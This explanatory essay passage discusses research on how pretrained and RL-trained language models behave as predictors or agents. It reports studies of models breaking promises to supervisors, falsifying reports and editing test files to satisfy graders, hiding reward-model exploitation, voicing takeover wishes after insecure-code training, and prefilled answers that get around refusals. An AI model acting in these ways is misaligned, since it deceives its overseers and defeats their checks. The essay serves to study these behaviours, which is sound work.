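Janus wrote about models that had only been pretrained. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, extend the idea to commercial assistants, though they don't claim the basic picture is original. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and whose traits largely explain how the product behaves. On this view, when hubcap calls a chat model, the next command is whatever the Assistant would probably type.

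Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from how training generalises. After researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Insecure code has no direct link to world domination, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious. When the training requests openly ask for insecure code, the wider malice doesn't appear. The model learns to write essentially the same code in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the code implies about its writer. This is the most persuasive evidence for persona selection, because a theory in which training simply strengthens habits would not obviously predict it.

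A character that a model plays can also have goals that nobody trained into the model. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. The researchers find it very implausible that Anthropic's training rewarded such a goal, but paperclips are common in stories about AI takeover. A search for hidden goals that looked only at what a model writes could therefore find one that came from the prompt.

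Evidence from inside the networks supports the same view. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls the insecure-code effect is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in models' activations that tracks how Assistant-like the current speaker is. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions of the models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues warn that representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case this evidence would make their view look stronger than it is.

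### What might be behind the Assistant

Even if the Assistant explains most of the model's behaviour, something else in it could have goals too. Marks and colleagues describe one view in which the model is a *shoggoth*, a tentacled alien that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons and could take it off. In the opposite view, the model is like an operating system or a simulation engine that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, so all the agency belongs to the character. A shoggoth that searched for ways to meet its goals would be a mesa-optimiser in the strict sense, while the neutral engine would be a predictor.

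They also consider an intermediate case, a *router* that only chooses which character to run. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The switch would still deceive the user, but examining each character's honesty would not reveal this, because Bob truthfully says he doesn't know and Alice never answers.

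When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file, as a pretrained model might. If an alien were using the chat format as a mask, one might expect some sign of it when the format is missing.

The other observation is harder to reconcile with a neutral engine. In a test message, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a dice problem, which the Assistant likes, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the user gave the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. On average, the model favoured the pleasant task across fifty versions, in half of which that task was assigned to tails. The pretrained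 version of the model typically stayed near 50%.

A predictor should assign equal probability to each side of a fair coin, so this post-trained model isn't purely a predictor. The result resembles the test with reboots and emptied caches, in which a preference for certain consequences would show up as distorted probabilities. But the preference here is the Assistant's known preference, not a hidden one. It may have affected how the model predicts the rest of the text, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues accept that a shoggoth that had adopted the Assistant's preferences would also explain the result, and they don't think their observations settle the question.

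### Filling the prompt with poor conduct

An agent and a predictor of that agent can issue the same commands for a long time. In *Agents vs predictors*, Hubinger looked for situations where they would behave differently. The easiest to set up, which he credits to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez, is a prompt full of examples of the model behaving badly. An agent whose goal is to behave well should do so despite the examples, while a predictor should infer from them that it is predicting a bad agent and keep behaving badly.

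Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a predictor starts with a 95% probability that a log comes from a careful administrator and 5% that it comes from a careless one. Careful administrators type a sloppy command 5% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. The first command then has about a 7% chance of being sloppy. Each sloppy command in the log multiplies the odds of a careless author by 0.50/0.05 = 10, so three of them change the odds from 1:19 to 1000:19. Although neither the model nor the disk has changed, the next command now has a 49% chance of being sloppy, compared with 5% for a careful agent.

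Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using wrong sums instead of misconduct. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right amount to its previous total, so an inherited mistake did not count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

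Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was clean, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models away from continuing the text and towards getting the sum right, which would make them more like agents. They may also have been helped by software that removes their earlier reasoning from the context, so that they work out each sum afresh. Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning never referred back to earlier answers, and that deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason first, so this second explanation could account for much of the result.

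In a more recent experiment, Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger and number each record, without reasoning first. Left alone, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in its history by ten. In all twenty runs the model went on counting from the wrong number, and none had recovered twenty steps later. When each new message began with the last correct number, all twenty runs returned to the right count within two steps. The experiment shows how completely such a model can depend on its own earlier output, but it isn't a clean test of agency, and Serval doesn't offer it as one. A clerk with only the altered ledger to go by might also have counted on from the mistake.

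Post-trained assistants can also behave like predictors here. Marks and colleagues mention that if someone writes the start of a compliant answer for the assistant, the model often helps with a request it would otherwise have refused.

Hubinger also suggests testing a model by giving it reliable information about what most helpful AIs do. A predictor of helpful AIs should shift towards that behaviour more than an agent that is trying to be helpful. The agent would shift too, since what other helpful AIs do is some evidence of what helps. The test can therefore show that one model is more like a predictor than another, but not whether a single model is a predictor or an agent. It also fails if the model doesn't accept the information as true.

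His last proposal uses traps, situations that tempt a deceptive AI to reveal itself. Suppose that 1% of deceptive AIs would fall for a certain trap. Any one deceptive agent then has a 99% chance of being one that never falls for it, however often one tries. A model that predicts deceptive AIs in general averages over all of them, so about one sample in a hundred should show the bad behaviour, and 300 samples would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

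Hubinger grants that a predictor of a deceptive AI may be as dangerous as an actual deceptive AI when it acts in the world. He still considers the predictor easier to deal with, because its predictions depend on the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore recommends prompts that make a human the likely author, and warns of models that end up predicting other AI systems without anyone noticing. A user can also restrain a predictor by example. A log that contains only small, local edits makes further small edits likely, whereas an agent determined to make a program faster would be harder to limit to such edits.

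### Taking its own action as evidence

A predictor imitating an expert can fail even if its predictions are perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains one way this happens, using a puzzle about two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The same puzzle works with two keys.

An expert knows which of two keys fits a lock. A model learns from records that show which key the expert took and what happened, but not how the expert knew. Half the records have key A and half have key B, and the lock always opens. For someone watching the expert, the correct conclusion is

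P(A fits | expert takes A) = 1

Now the model has to act in the expert's place. It doesn't know which key fits, so it gives each a probability of one half, and the software draws key A. The text now reads as if an expert had taken key A, and the model predicts with certainty that the lock will open. But a random draw carries no information about the lock. The correct probability is

P(A fits | do(take A)) = 1/2

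where *do* marks an action that somebody has imposed from outside, so that it isn't evidence about whatever would normally have caused it. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a *self-delusion*. One can learn from the effects of one's own actions, but not from having chosen them.

A shell loop returns the effects, which helps, but the false evidence has to be overcome first. Suppose the expert picks the right key 90% of the time at each attempt, and the lock is stiff, so that even the right key opens it only 80% of the time. The model draws key A and the lock stays shut. If it counts its own draw as an expert's choice, the probability that A fits is still

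(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 64%

If the model ignored the draw and used only the failure, the figure would be 17%. When it samples what the expert would do next, the deluded model tries key A again 61% of the time, compared with 23% for a model that treats its actions correctly. This may partly explain why the loops of 2023 kept repeating failed steps.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ordinary text. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". Writers who name an author usually know who it was, so once the name is in the context, the model goes on to defend its guess. In a shell the consequences can be worse. Administrators sometimes delete a backup because they know of a second copy that the log never mentions. A model that imitates the deletion will probably continue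 the log as if there were a second copy.

In theory, the remedy is to treat past commands as interventions and only their results as evidence. This requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the commands in the training text, and these are often missing from the text. But if the relevant facts are already visible, the delusion disappears, because the choice of command adds no information about them. So a prompt that makes the model list folders and look for copies before deleting anything removes some of the problem.

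Douglas and colleagues tested another remedy, training the model on its own runs. They used a game with a padlock that opens when fifteen switches match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code were always the same and the last five were random. A small transformer learned from the games of experts who knew the whole code, so it could learn the first ten positions but had no way of knowing the rest. In the experts' games, touching one of the last five switches always meant setting it correctly. The experimenters then let the model play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it further on these games:

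| Model | Delusion measure | Codes found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts' games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | Not measured | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions about whether the lock will open and the true probabilities. Further training cut it to about an eighth of its former value but hardly changed the success rate. The training corrected the model's false confidence, but it couldn't teach the model a code it had never seen. The comparison with random play also shows why developers start from imitation, because the experts' games had already taught the model most of what there was to learn.

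### Judging a first move by how others would follow it

One can turn a predictor into an agent by *conditioning* on success, which means asking it what people did in the cases that went well. The heading "How I freed ten gigabytes without losing any photos" does this because it indicates that the log ends in success. Douglas and colleagues found a new problem with this method, which they named *predictor-policy incoherence*.

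Suppose there are two ways to begin clearing the disk. The safe move is to empty the cache, which frees enough space half the time. The risky move is to start shifting a large folder to another drive. It always works if the remaining commands are right, but the people in the training logs get them right only 10% of the time, and otherwise they fail. Half of them begin with each move. Among the successful logs, the share that began with the risky move is

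P(risky | success) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/6

So a predictor conditioned on success chooses the risky move one time in six, which is how often successful people chose it. But once the predictor has made the risky move, it continues as a successful person would, and every person who succeeded after that move got the remaining commands right. Its own chance of success is therefore 100% after the risky move and 50% after the safe one. An agent that took its own skill into account would always choose the risky move, but the predictor mostly avoids it because other people would usually have got the remaining commands wrong.

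Retraining on its own successful runs corrects this gradually. The predictor's runs begin with the risky and the safe move in the ratio 1:5. All the risky runs succeed and half the safe ones do, so the successful runs have a ratio of 1:2.5, or 2:5. The retrained model starts from those odds, and each further round doubles them again:

| | Odds of risky to safe | Risky move chosen | Overall success |
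|---|---|---|---|
| People in the logs | 1:1 | 50% | 30% |
| Predictor conditioned on success | 1:5 | 17% | 58% |
| After one round of retraining | 2:5 | 29% | 64% |
| After two rounds | 4:5 | 44% | 72% |
| After three rounds | 8:5 | 62% | 81% |

After nine rounds the model chooses the risky move 99% of the time. Before any retraining, the predictor already outperforms the people it learned from, so imitation doesn't limit a system to its demonstrators' level. At that stage the predictor is still far from the best it could do with its existing skills.

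Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated rounds of this kind lead to an optimal policy in the limit. Their proof covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and actions, and an all-or-nothing reward at the end. The starting model must also give every action a nonzero probability. Filtering for success would never make the risky plan more common if nobody in the logs had ever completed it.

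The experiment used noughts and crosses. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters was trained on all 255,168 possible games and then played against random moves, conditioned on winning. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, it averaged 0.71 when it moved first. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it moved first in all the new training games. Incoherence, measured by comparing the model's moves with and without conditioning on a win, fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63 in games where the model moved first. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a decline only in the limit, but the experiment is stronger evidence that the model's play improved than that the model became more coherent.

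Conditioning on success can also produce a self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model treats a goal someone has chosen as information about the world. In real logs, the heading "Freed ten gigabytes" means that the disk had ten gigabytes to free. If the disk holds only photographs, the heading is false, but the model may still continue the log as if there were a large, useless folder to find.

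### What to expect in a shell loop

For a model that has only been pretrained, these results lead to fairly specific predictions:

| Situation | A predictor imitating an administrator | An agent pursuing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The log already contains careless commands | Becomes more careless | Stays careful |
| An earlier command rested on a guess | Continues as if the guess had been informed | Allows for its having been a guess |
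| The best plan needs many exact steps that people often get wrong | Tends to avoid the plan | Uses the plan if it can carry out the steps itself |

An evaluator could try all of these on a spare machine, and some of the remedies are easy to add to a loop. Restarting with a clean context removes the record of bad commands. Checking the disk again before each step works like Serval's reminder, provided the reading comes from the machine and not from the model's own notes.

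Raymond D (2024) argues in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* that agents made from conditioned predictors can perform well without being utility maximisers, and so won't resist certain kinds of shutdown. Douglas and colleagues suggest choosing training data that preserves the two failures, so that a powerful model stays mistaken about what it could achieve.

Whether these differences fade as models become more capable depends on where the capability comes from, and more parameters and more human text aren't enough to remove them. The problems with the keys and the disk plans would arise even with a perfect predictor, because they come from using its predictions as decisions. A better predictor may even be quicker to detect that a log looks like careless work, and so predict more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found more self-conditioning in larger models.

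Training on the model's own runs reduces the differences, and nearly all current coding agents have had some of this training. Pretraining text also now contains many logs of AI agents, which usually had no private knowledge when they chose a command. A model that recognises its context as such a log should be less prone to the delusion that a command is a sign of hidden knowledge, even without further training, though nobody seems to have measured this.

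As the differences fade, the prompt full of poor conduct also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose post-training has raised the odds that the author is careful from 19:1 to 1,000,000:1, and each sloppy command divides those odds by ten. After three sloppy commands the odds are still 1,000:1, and the model behaves as well as a careful agent would. After nine, they are 1,000:1 against a careful author. An evaluator who stops at three can't distinguish a careful agent from a predictor that assigns a very high probability to a careful author.

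## Whether further training puts goals into the weights

After training a model to predict text, developers of current coding agents also train it by reinforcement learning on shell and coding tasks. The model works inside a loop much like hubcap's, and a *grader*, usually automated, scores the result, for example by running a program's tests. Because the loop is now part of training, training can favour a command because of its consequences.

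### What reinforcement learning rewards

Write τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T) for a whole rollout of commands and outputs, and R(τ) for its score, the *reward*. Training looks for the weights Θ that give the highest average reward over rollouts that the model itself produces:

J(Θ) = E[R(τ)]

The simplest method repeatedly moves the weights in the direction

∇J = E[(R(τ) − b) Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | g, hₜ; Θ)]

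where b is the average reward. Every command in a better-than-average rollout becomes more probable, and every command in a worse one becomes less so. Because the score of the whole rollout multiplies the term for each command, an early command can become more probable thanks to something that happened twenty commands later.

In the earlier example of the permission error, a perfect predictor would retry with administrator rights as often as people do, although this rarely works. Reinforcement learning would make the model empty the cache instead more and more often, until it nearly always did so.

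Further training on rollouts also removes an argument against the model having lasting preferences. In pretraining, a preference for predictable consequences only lowers accuracy, because the real log determines what comes next. But the model's own commands help determine what comes next in a rollout, so a preference for certain consequences can raise the score.

Training of this kind changes how a model behaves over a whole run. *SciLENS* (2026) describes an agent that uses tools to gather scientific evidence. Over 1,200 training steps, its reward rose to nearly 80. It began with about 48 tool calls per task, and that number first fell, then rose as the agent explored more, and finally fell again.

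Further training bears more directly on the selection condition in the strict definition of a mesa-optimiser, because the base optimiser now selects weights for what whole rollouts achieve. People still write the loop, so the deployed system as a whole fails that condition. The search and objective conditions remain open, because a model can learn to empty the cache after a permission error without comparing any outcomes.

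A participant in the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* nevertheless expects reasoning about outcomes to spread, arguing that training that rewards outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Another participant replied that this depends on how developers write the reward, since they could also score the means a model uses.

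A model's weights can hold an aim that no prompt mentions. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built and released a model as a test case for auditors. They trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and to hide that it does so. It is harder to establish whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

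The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI. In the study, a model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that cares about the developers' wishes. Telling the two apart requires changing the model's belief about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

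Stating the new belief in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or realise it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers written as if the belief were true. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show a model acting on that information, so the model being trained has no behaviour to copy.

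Changing one belief isn't enough either. If a model learns that graders prefer a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. Each model therefore learned about two parties with opposite preferences. In one copy the grader G preferred feature f, such as one of two equivalent ways to build a list in Python, while another party D, such as users, preferred the alternative. In a second copy they swapped sides. The measure is

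gap = rate of f (G wants f, D doesn't) − rate of f (D wants f, G doesn't)

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

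They then took four checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions, making 144 in all. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on coding tasks that begin with a promise. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on coding tasks with a moral dilemma and on a set of agentic programming exercises.

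A further test used the tasks with the promise to put honesty itself at stake. In these tasks, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then can finish its coding task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

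| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at roughly the 87% rate, which would make sense if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

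### Whether reward-seeking is a mesa-objective

The late checkpoint's written reasoning sometimes contains everything that was in the scratchpad note about the cache. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues admit they picked for effect, the model considered reporting honestly that it couldn't finish. It predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark the attempt as a failure, and it made the promise and then broke it.

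The transcript includes options, a standard for choosing between them and a decision, and the user didn't supply the standard. The belief about what graders want came from the documents, and the readiness to act on it grew during reinforcement learning. If this reasoning guides the choice, both the search and the objective came from training, and the model in the rollout fits the strict definition much better than one that compares options under a prompted goal. The difference between 87% and 9% shows that the belief affects the choice, but not that the written comparison does, and Højmark and colleagues note that such reasoning often doesn't match the final action.

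How often a model mentions graders is a poor guide to reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% and 32% of transcripts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account on OpenAI's research blog, describes a test in which a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

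Some early evidence also comes from inside networks. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments where cheating is easier from those where it is harder, and that this distinction grew over training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This provides some of the evidence that was missing for text-trained models, namely a representation of an outcome that affects what a model does. However, the outcome in this case is a good score, and the evidence comes from training environments.

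*Reward hacking* differs from reward-seeking, though people often confuse them. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that steers a boat in circles in a game, which earns points, but has no concept of reward. Conversely, a model can be reward-seeking even when its output looks perfect, as when it considers faking a test result but does the honest work because it reasons that the grader would probably notice.

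Training a model to edit tests can still make it favour the grader more. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models changed their coding style to suit the grader.

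The rise over training was seen in one run of one model family, and even the early checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce the effect, or the model may not have absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own documents many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method failed. The Olmo result is at least a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

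### Why varied training might favour it

A lookup table of good commands for every training task would earn full reward without any concept of a grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits spread during training even when full reward doesn't require them. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework that measures the separate training pressures on a trait, and tests it on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

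An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In a simplified version, let p be the share of rollouts in which the model reasons about reward. Let s₁ be the success rate of those rollouts and s₀ the success rate of the rest. Average reward is then ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀. If training adjusts z, the log-odds of p, to increase average reward, then z changes at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

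Reward-seeking becomes more common during training when it succeeds more often than the alternative, a collection of tricks each learned in its own environment.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 rollouts, and 5% of them involve reasoning about reward. Suppose also that this skill carries over fully between environments and reaches a success rate of n/(n + 500) after n rollouts of practice. Local tricks are easier to learn, at n/(n + 100), but don't carry over at all. With invented numbers like these, the variety of the training decides which wins:

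| Environments | Practice per local trick | Success of local tricks | Success of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 rollouts | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 rollouts | 9% | 50% |

Because of the factor p(1 − p), reward-seeking that begins in one rollout in 2,000 initially spreads about 95 times more slowly than if it begins in one in twenty. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer" and focuses on the model's state when heavy reinforcement learning begins. In *Physics of RL*, greater variety can make up for a rarer start, and the variety required roughly follows a power law in the starting frequency.

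These results depend on reward-seeking having an average advantage in skill and transferring at least as well as direct skills. The model behind them also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task, which its author calls probably quite unrealistic. A reward-seeker still has to know how to use a shell. One commenter argued that if reward-seeking depends entirely on such local skills, training would not favour the extra reasoning it involves. Another suggested that narrower drives might make the best strategies easier to notice.

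Training in varied environments favours general strategies, which include both seeking reward and doing what the GOAL line says. These earn the same reward wherever the grader checks the stated goal properly. If the grader is flawed, reward-seeking has an advantage that variety alone does not give it, because it can earn reward without meeting the stated goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that motivations similar to an interest in reward on the current task are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks.

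### A lasting objective or a triggered habit

Many learned behaviours need no objective. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models by the computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can activate. One example is a robot's rule to grab whatever it classifies as rubbish near the centre of its view. By following this rule, the robot may leave a room spotless without having any representation of a clean room.

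A coding model could likewise have a habit of skipping difficult tests. If it learns that skipped tests now count as failures, the habit should persist whenever the usual cue appears, whereas an objective of scoring well should make the model try something else. Such an objective should also affect tasks that share no surface features with the training tasks, and it should sometimes override the prompted goal when the two conflict. The contrastive experiments provide evidence on how the model responds to changed scoring and on conflicts with the prompted goal, but mostly within coding.

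Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, which allows for an intermediate case. A model might reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training and follow simpler rules in ordinary chat. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes how this could happen when developers alternate between training objectives. The model may learn one general strategy, separate strategies for separate contexts, or strategies that keep replacing each other, depending partly on how easily it can tell the environments apart.

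In the disk script, the loop itself could be the trigger, because a goal, a shell prompt and a series of return codes look very much like a training task. The weights might then hold an objective that is active when the model runs in the script and inactive when it writes a birthday poem. That objective would still come from training, and editing the GOAL line would not remove it.

Changes of direction over time are harder to interpret. Arike, Donoway and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent can gradually move away from the goal people gave it. The cause may be the accumulated text, as in the experiments on self-conditioning, or something in the weights. If fresh runs with unrelated histories all drift towards the same outcome, the weights are the more likely cause.

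Training can confine cheating to a part of the weights that developers can remove. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, used a monitor to detect cheating in small models and confined the resulting weight changes to a designated set of extra parameters. Deleting these parameters after training prevented cheating, and the models kept what they had learned about the real task. It also prevented cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, which suggests that the two kinds of cheating shared something inside the model, which could be an objective or just a broad habit.

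### How much post-training adds

A model that solves far more tasks after reinforcement learning hasn't necessarily gained new abilities. Suppose a pretrained model fixes a certain bug in 2% of its attempts, and further training raises this to 60%. The pretrained model would have a 99.4% chance of fixing the bug at least once in 250 attempts, so the ability was already present and training made it reliable. If the starting rate were one in 100,000, all 250 attempts would almost certainly fail, and it would be more natural to say that training added the ability.

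*Select and Improve* (2026) separates two effects of reinforcement learning in a controlled setting. Reinforcement learning can select among strategies from the pretraining data, or it can improve a strategy. The experiments showed that it can train the model to use different pretraining strategies for different problems, and that selection sometimes contributes more than improvement. Variety in the pretraining data therefore matters, because reinforcement learning can select only strategies that are already there.

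The weight changes are also surprisingly simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training algorithms. A weight matrix W becomes W + ΔW during training, and the study approximated each change by its single most important component:

ΔW ≈ σuvᵀ

This component adds output in one fixed direction u, in proportion to how well the input matches another direction v. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it requires 8,193 numbers instead of almost 17 million, yet it recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. *Neural Thickets* (2026) supports the same conclusion, finding that models specialised for various tasks lie densely around the pretrained weights. Its training method tries random changes to the weights, checks them and combines the predictions of the resulting models.

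Such results make it plausible that much of the machinery is in place before reinforcement learning begins. They don't prove it, because a small change in weights can have large effects on behaviour. Either turning on a planner or turning on reward-seeking could take only a small change.

For agents, one can look at which part of the work improved. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for information, some of which started from purely pretrained models. Reinforcement learning had raised their scores by up to 32 percentage points. Selvendran divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the query, and extracting the final answer. Within a single run, either the old or the new version of the model can fill each role, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The credit for a role is its *Shapley value*, the gain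 from switching that role to the new version, averaged over every order of switching the four roles.

Writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Extracting the answer accounted for more of it in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers. In smaller pretrained models, the gain depended on combining new reasoning with new decisions. An agent's score can therefore rise a great deal because it searches for longer or states its answer properly, even if it hasn't learned to look for different things.

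Training that only makes existing abilities more reliable can still produce a new result over a whole rollout. In the earlier ten-step task without retries, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 98% would raise the share of completed runs from 11% to 82%, even though no step required a new skill.

Goals may come about in the same way. Pretraining text contains plenty of people who study to pass the exam rather than to learn the subject, so reinforcement learning could produce a reward-seeker by making an existing character the default in graded tasks, much as Marks and colleagues think post-training selects the Assistant. The tendency would then be in the trained model's weights in the sense that matters for the disk script, because it would appear without anyone asking for it.

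### What "pretrained" now means

Many purely pretrained models have learned from more than human writing, which makes them a less clean baseline than they seem. The public web contains text by language models, including published logs of coding agents. Developers can also add model-written text on purpose, often in *midtraining*. This is a late stage of text prediction on a smaller, selected mix that may include worked solutions and records of tool use. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* counts midtraining, along with pretraining and a first round of fine-tuning on examples, among the stages that shape a model before heavy reinforcement learning.

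Unlike an administrator's log, an agent's log may contain commands that reinforcement learning selected for their results. A model that learns to predict such a log also learns to imitate those commands. A developer who keeps only the successful logs selects for results a second time, as in the earlier retraining example. Every training step is still ordinary text prediction, and the model has no reward of its own.

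Model-written data can carry traits that a reader would not notice. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed three lineages of models that began with one trained on text about owls. Later models were trained only on numbers. After one generation, 56% of the models' answers to a set of test prompts still showed the trait, and after ten generations 21% did. None of the original model's 300 answers showed it. A probe of the tenth generation's activations found more of the trait than the answers showed, at about 47% to 58% of the first teacher's level, depending on the layer.

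Højmark and colleagues' method is another example, because they taught the models about graders through next-token prediction on documents in the style of pretraining text. About twenty million tokens per copy, far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining, were enough to change how a model wrote code. Post-training had already given those models a tendency to satisfy graders, so the experiment doesn't show that such documents would create that tendency in a model that had only been pretrained. But documents about graders and rewards are now common in ordinary training text, so even before reinforcement learning begins, a model can learn from them what its graders are likely to check.

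## Which dangers depend on where the goal is held

A command that deletes someone's photographs does the same damage whether it serves a goal in the prompt or one that training put into the weights. Some writers conclude that it hardly matters where the goal is held, while others think it matters a great deal because people can read and correct a prompted goal but not a learned one.

### One line of shell command

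In September 2021, Yudkowsky, who had rejected the tool-AI proposal in 2012, discussed a similar idea with Richard Ngo in a written conversation. Ngo thought people could build systems that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less agentic. Evolution had selected humans for their ability to survive and compete, but an AI trained to prove theorems or answer questions would have little use for that ability. Such systems might help with safety research before anyone built an AI that tried to seize power.

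Yudkowsky answered that abilities that look separate often rely on the same machinery. A system trained only to drive red cars will also be very close to being able to drive blue ones. Ngo then suggested a planner that only writes plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky thought this would be little safer. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person copies it into an email.

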